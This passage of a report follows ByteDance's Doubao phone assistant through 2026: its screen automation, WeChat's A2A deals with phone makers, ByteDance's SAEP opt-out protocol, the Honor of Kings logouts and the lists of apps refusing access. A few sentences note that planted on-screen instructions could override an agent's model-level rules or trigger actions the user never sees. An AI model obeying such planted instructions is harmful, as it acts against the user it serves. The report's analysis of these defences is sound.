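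The Huawei case is some evidence that Tencent's privacy concern was sincere. A phone that reads private conversations to recommend restaurants raises a privacy problem, and Tencent objected to it eight years before the M153. Tencent's motive in the Feishu case looks much more commercial, because a link in a chat gives no access to the rest of the chat and Feishu competes with Tencent's own office software. Tencent cited privacy both times, so that explanation alone is weak evidence of its motive.

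Two lawyers at the Fudan seminar, Jiang Guoqiang and Mei Zhen, thought commercial interest was the realistic reason for most blocking, and that security and fraud prevention were often the public explanation. Tencent's and Alibaba's own products fit this view. Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and the travel service Fliggy in January 2026, and in June WeChat began letting mini-program developers open their services to AI, according to Shenlan Caijing's *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026). So neither company objected to AI ordering things for users. But an app's owner can more easily control and secure an assistant that uses an interface the owner designed than one that taps on the screen, so these products are also compatible with a genuine security concern.

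ByteDance also stood to gain traffic. It owns Douyin, which has a large shopping business, and an assistant that chooses between shops could favor Douyin. Some participants in the Chinese debate therefore want to regulate agents as digital gatekeepers and stop Doubao from steering users to Douyin. Sacks reports this proposal but does not accuse ByteDance of steering users this way.

Zhai argued that some super apps resemble essential facilities, meaning that others cannot reasonably compete without access to them. If the company behind such an app is dominant in its market and refuses third-party agents without a valid reason, it may be abusing its dominance under China's Anti-Monopoly Law. He also thought the rule against "malicious incompatibility" in the Anti-Unfair Competition Law could apply. Jiang pointed out that dominance is difficult to prove in China. A complainant who proved it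 would still have to address the app's security justification.

Mei described a more practical test based on the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on very large platforms. A platform that lets its own assistant perform a task should give other companies' assistants equivalent access unless it has a good reason not to. Under this test, a bank that allowed no agent to make transfers could defend its refusal, while a shopping app that let only its own assistant compare prices would find it harder to justify doing so. China had no such general duty, and Sacks heard from industry contacts in Beijing that regulators were watching the phone in use before deciding whether to intervene.

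### WeChat's arrangement with other phone makers

On 4 June 2026 Tencent's customer service confirmed that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo on an "agent-to-agent", or A2A, connection. Honor, the brand from the 2017 dispute, had it first. Owners of recent Honor phones could ask the phones' assistant, YOYO, to send a friend a WeChat message or start a voice or video call. A source quoted in the Beijing News' *发微信不用再点开了？手机厂商和微信做了这件事* (2026) said about half of Honor's active devices supported this.

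The phone's assistant sends WeChat an instruction, and WeChat carries it out and returns the result. Wallstreetcn's *腾讯客服：微信正与华为、小米等多家手机厂商合作推出A2A助手功能* reports that the process uses dual authorisation, presumably from the user and WeChat. The user has to approve the function the first time. YOYO does not need screenshots or simulated taps, so WeChat's fraud checks should not flag the request as coming from a bot.

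This arrangement is better for a simple message because WeChat can identify the request as coming from an assistant, which would also help to establish who made a mistake. But Tencent's customer service described only two functions, messages and calls. An assistant limited to these could not make payments or read chats. If two friends agreed on dinner in a chat, someone would have to repeat the details before the assistant could book the table. An industry source expected WeChat to leave out anything involving money at first and add functions gradually.

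Screen automation can attempt anything a person can do on the screen, and the assistant's maker does not have to adapt it to each app. Experts at a forum held by the Global Times also stressed this advantage. With A2A, WeChat chooses every function and can presumably withdraw any of them. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, asked whether phone makers would accept an arrangement that gave WeChat the final say. He thought separate deals between companies would be hard to extend without a common standard, and called A2A a compromise between phone makers and internet companies that would probably not last.

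A2A has its own security problems. Ma Jihua warned that an error or a malicious instruction could cause an action that the user never sees on the screen. With screen automation, a user who is watching at least has a chance to notice a mistake, such as a wrong name, and stop it.

Tencent's list of partners included five of China's largest phone brands. It did not include ZTE, whose phone carried the Doubao assistant.

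## From September 2026: the consumer version and the apps that refused it

ZTE showed its second Doubao phone, the NaviX Ultra, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 but did not start selling it until September. Ni Fei attributed the delay to work on security and compliance, according to the Shanghai Securities News' *150余款应用拒绝接入！豆包手机助手还能怎么玩？* (2026). In May, the Cyberspace Administration of China and two other central government bodies had issued guidance calling for controls on AI agents' permissions and behaviour. Yicai reported in a headline on 1 September that the "Doubao phone" had obtained the licence a new phone needs to connect to China's public networks. That licence covers the phone as telecoms equipment and does not determine whether its assistant may operate WeChat.

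ByteDance released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September and also offered it to M153 owners. The NaviX Ultra followed two days later. It cost between 5,999 and 7,499 yuan depending on memory, according to Eastmoney's *豆包二代手机努比亚NaviX Ultra发布 国补到手价5499元起* (2026), so the cheapest model cost about 70% more than the M153.

National Business Daily's *“豆包手机”努比亚NaviX Ultra预约量突破36万人* (2026) reported that JD.com had taken 369,000 reservations by the morning before the launch. Nubia then announced that sales had passed 100 million yuan within one second. At the official prices, that is roughly 13,000 to 17,000 phones, a small fraction of the reservations, but it covers only the first second of sales.

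*Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the assistant's ability to operate other companies' apps, which had caused the trouble in December, was now only a beta. ByteDance admitted that the assistant's reliability and its cooperation with other apps still needed work, according to Zhidongxi's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026). Ifeng Tech's *努比亚NaviX Ultra发布* (2026) gives the official success rate for whole tasks as above 80%. That could still mean almost one failure in five, and the number is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks ByteDance chose.

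### New features and the same permission

Huxiu's columnist pointed out on launch day that the assistant still used INJECT_EVENTS, the system permission for simulated touches. New features included a fingerprint reader in the side button, which let the owner wake the assistant and verify her identity with one press. The assistant could now also search photos, text messages and notes stored on the phone, transcribe recordings and tell the speakers apart, and work in the background while the owner queued up further requests.

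For some services, ByteDance no longer needed to automate the screen. Ifeng Tech reports that the assistant connected to the taxi company Caocao and ByteDance's own Soda Music, and had an interface to Feishu. The assistant also kept a log of its operations, which the lawyer Chi Cheng had asked for in the debate over liability.

Just before the launch, the assistant passed a security assessment by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. IT Home reported that it received grade L5 on a scale from L1 to L5. The assessment examined confidential computing, the isolation of data on ByteDance's servers that the preview's white paper had described. Its 15 test items covered the phone, the connection between phone and cloud, and the connections between cloud services. They included key management, access control, tamper-resistant logging and remote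 attestation.

In December 2025, ByteDance was still building remote attestation, the phone's check on a server's software. According to IT Home, the server now decrypts the data only inside an environment that has passed this check.

This addresses part of the December criticism. The test items that IT Home names do not cover whether the assistant taps the right button, resists instructions planted on the screen, captures only as much of the screen as the task requires, or has the app developer's consent. An assistant could get the top grade for protecting a screenshot in transit even if it should not have taken the screenshot.

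### How SAEP works

ByteDance responded to the issue of consent with the Screen Automation Execution Protocol (SAEP), published with the consumer version. Developers use it to declare what the assistant may do in their apps. They can submit a form or email ByteDance and have its staff enter the settings, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* (2026).

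The declaration can cover a whole app, particular pages or particular kinds of action. The Beijing News reports that a developer can forbid everything, or only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. A shopping app could therefore let the assistant search its catalogue but block it from the checkout page.

The Paper's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026) describes how the phone applies the declaration. The phone stores it as a policy that software can read. Before the assistant acts, the system confirms which agent is making the request. It then decides whether to allow the action based on the developer's policy, the phone's own security rules and the user's authorisation. If it refuses, it blocks the action at the point where it grants screenshots or taps, so the block does not depend on the AI model following the policy. The system also records who requested what action on which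 page, which policy applied and what happened.

This is a better safeguard than an instruction to the model, which a planted message might override. But the developer still has to trust ByteDance and ZTE, which control both the assistant and the system meant to restrain it.

ByteDance set a 30-day notice period, until 14 October, during which the assistant operated only the phone's own apps, ByteDance's apps and third-party apps that had expressly agreed. After that, ByteDance would let the assistant operate other apps unless their developers had refused, opening them gradually according to the level of risk. Developers could still refuse later, and ByteDance promised to respond within three working days and to update its public refusal list every Wednesday.

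In September the assistant could not operate Taobao, which refused it, or JD.com, which had not refused it by mid-October, so an owner could not use it to compare kettles on the two. Kuaikeji's *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026) relayed tests from just after the launch in which the assistant worked with ByteDance's apps but not with JD.com or Taobao's quick-delivery service.

After 14 October, the assistant still will not read or tap the screen in Taobao, though the phone's owner can open the app and search for kettles by hand. JD.com becomes eligible for use by the assistant without having done anything. The assistant may not get access the next day, because ByteDance decides JD.com's risk level and when to open apps at that level. If JD.com then objects, it can submit a refusal, and the assistant has to stop using the app.

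### Whether silence is consent

Huxiu's columnist compared SAEP to a neighbour who gives you 30 days to object and then walks in through any door you have not locked, and the first Doubao phone to one who broke in through the window. He contrasted SAEP with Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions, where developers first declare which functions an assistant may call. WeChat's own assistant, Xiaowei, requires both the developer and the user to switch access on.

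The objection is strongest for small developers. Tencent has lawyers who will notice a new protocol from ByteDance, while the maker of a little-used recipe app may never hear of it. The Southern Metropolis Daily's *153款App拒绝豆包手机助手操作，阿里腾讯系占比过半* (2026) reports that ByteDance emailed developers and accepted replies as declarations, but an unanswered email is weak evidence of agreement because the right person may not have opened it.

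Zheng Senwen, a senior engineer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, defended the protocol in China Central Television's *豆包手机助手，为何被百余款App“拒绝”？* (2026). He argued that apps' fraud checks often mistake an agent acting for its user for malicious software, and that a notice period gives the companies time to negotiate before a conflict. A standard declaration also makes it easier to deal with thousands of apps. If ByteDance needed a signed agreement from each one, most would probably stay closed to the assistant simply because no one had arranged an agreement.

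The broadcaster likened SAEP to robots.txt, the file that lists which pages on a website search engines should leave alone. The comparison helps ByteDance, because robots.txt also allows access unless a site refuses it, and the web came to accept that. But a search engine mostly reads public pages, whereas the assistant works inside a person's account and can place orders there. Robots.txt is also a shared convention, and if every phone maker invented its own version of SAEP, a developer would have to find and refuse each one.

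### The Honor of Kings logouts

On the evening of 24 September, eight days after the NaviX Ultra went on sale, owners began to report that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was logging them out when they signed in or tried to join a match. The game displayed a warning about an abnormal device environment. Some players found their accounts suspended. The technology site GeekPark reports that the stated reason was using a third-party tool.

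ByteDance denied that the assistant had done anything in the game. In a statement carried by National Business Daily, it said there had been no improper taps, cheating software or simulated actions. It apologised to users and said it had contacted Tencent but had not received a clear reply. It advised users to stop trying to log in on the phone for now, and to appeal to the game's customer service if they had lost access to their accounts.

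The denial is believable because the notice period was still running, so under ByteDance's own rules the assistant should not have been operating any Tencent app. GeekPark also cites press tests in which the game's checks reacted to the phone even with screen automation switched off, though it does not name the testers or describe the method. If the tests were right, the checks were reacting to something about the phone itself, perhaps system software that could inject touches, whether or not it did.

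An unnamed source told The Paper that Honor of Kings had used the same security measures for some time and had not changed them to target the phone, TechWeb reported. Tencent Games also has a general rule against unauthorised software, plug-ins and systems, according to Lü (2026), in *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*. Both sides may have been telling the truth, since the rule could be old and the assistant inactive.

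The date is harder to explain, because players should have run into trouble on 16 September if neither the phone nor the rule had changed. Perhaps few had tried the game by then, or a software update changed what Tencent's checks detected on the phone. Tencent might also have added the phone to a database without considering that a rule change. In mid-October, Yicai Global still described the cause as unconfirmed.

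The case also exposed a gap in SAEP. The protocol lets a developer stop the assistant from operating its app, but it cannot make the developer let people use the app on the phone. Honor of Kings logged these players out even though they had been playing by hand. The game later appeared on the refusal list, which by itself should leave people free to play by hand.

### The list of 14 October

When the notice period ended, ByteDance published a list of the apps that had refused, and press reports that day gave three different totals. Li (2026), in *151款第三方应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, reported 151 at 11:18 a.m. The Southern Metropolis Daily reported 153 by early afternoon and explained that ByteDance had updated the list. By late evening the list contained 155 apps. Some journalists kept using the first version, so 151 also appears in articles from that afternoon and the next day.

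The Paper breaks down the final version as follows, with examples partly from other reports:

| Company | Apps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and affiliates | 66 | WeChat, QQ, Tencent Meeting, Honor of Kings |
| Alibaba and affiliates | 23 | Taobao, Alipay, Gaode, Qwen |
| Kuaishou and affiliates | 14 | the short-video app Kuaishou, Kling AI |
| Meituan and affiliates | 11 | Meituan |
| Ezviz and affiliates | 7 | home-security apps |
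| Others | 34 | Pinduoduo, Xiaohongshu, Didi, DeepSeek, Kimi, several banks, the three big telecom operators |

The true number of refusals may be higher, because ByteDance marked the Tencent and Alibaba entries "including but not limited to". The total is also a poor measure of how much owners lost. They could manage without most of Tencent's 66 apps, but few people in China go a day without WeChat.

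The list doesn't include reasons. Lü suggests that social apps worry about private messages, shopping apps about mistaken orders and refunds, and games about cheating. Privacy is an obvious concern for home cameras, but much less so for the chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi, which compete directly with Doubao. Lü attributes the chatbots' refusals to competition and control.

The apps that refused the Doubao assistant were rejecting only that assistant and its method of access. Gaode let agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, and Alipay was also open to AI phones. According to a Beijing News headline from the same week, the AI company StepFun had launched a phone, the STEPX Neo, with access to more than 300 services through Alipay's assistant.

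IDC analyst Guo Tianxiang had expected this in September. He thought Tencent's and Alibaba's apps would hardly ever connect fully to a product centred on Doubao, because every company involved wanted to keep the initiative. Jiemian's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手* reports his comment and adds that if refusals continued, ByteDance would have to rely more on interfaces and on functions within the phone.

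### ByteDance excludes finance

By 22 October the list had grown to 166 apps. Ifeng Tech's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026) counts 22 additions, including Air China, the classified-ads site 58.com, the fitness app Keep and the audio platform Ximalaya. It compares the new list with the 151 apps of the first morning, so some of its additions, such as Didi, had already been added in the updates of 14 October. Adding 22 apps to 151 would give 173, not 166. The missing seven are probably financial apps, because ByteDance had stopped listing those individually and grouped them into a single category.

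This change mattered more than the number. ByteDance itself now barred its assistant from financial apps, whether or not their developers had refused. The category includes banks, trusts, payments, online finance and lending. Under SAEP alone, the December 2025 suspension could have ended for any bank that missed the deadline. Only a few had refused by name, and GeekPark noted on 17 October that most of the big state banks and leading brokerages were not on the list.

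Alipay had been on the list since 14 October as one of the apps for which Alibaba had refused access. As a payment app, it now also fell under ByteDance's own exclusion, although Ifeng Tech does not mention it by name. The assistant would therefore have to stay out of Alipay even if Alibaba withdrew its refusal. ByteDance's exclusion was also stricter than the financial sector's voluntary standard, which would allow automation with an institution's authorisation.

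### Apps that had not refused

JD.com was the most valuable app still missing from the list in mid-October. GeekPark also notes the absence of the video platforms iQiyi and Bilibili and the car-control apps of BYD, Nio, XPeng and Li Auto. Baidu had refused only for its maps. GeekPark's explanation is that companies refuse if they make their money from the time people spend in their apps, and wait if they mainly want orders, wherever these come from. This fits JD.com fairly well but not iQiyi or Bilibili, which depend on viewers' attention as much as Kuaishou does.

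Some of these companies may not have decided yet. GeekPark gave Mango TV as one example of an app that had not refused, but five days later it was on the list. Ifeng Tech did not name any of the other examples among the additions.

Nubia kept selling the phone. On 10 November it opened preorders for a 6,999-yuan special edition with a relief design based on Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, according to Kuaikeji's *第二代豆包手机！努比亚NaviX Ultra星空典藏版预售 6999元* (2026). It cost 500 yuan more than the standard model with the same memory. As far as public reports show, ByteDance had reached no agreement with Tencent or Alibaba by early December, and no Chinese court or regulator had ruled on the phone.
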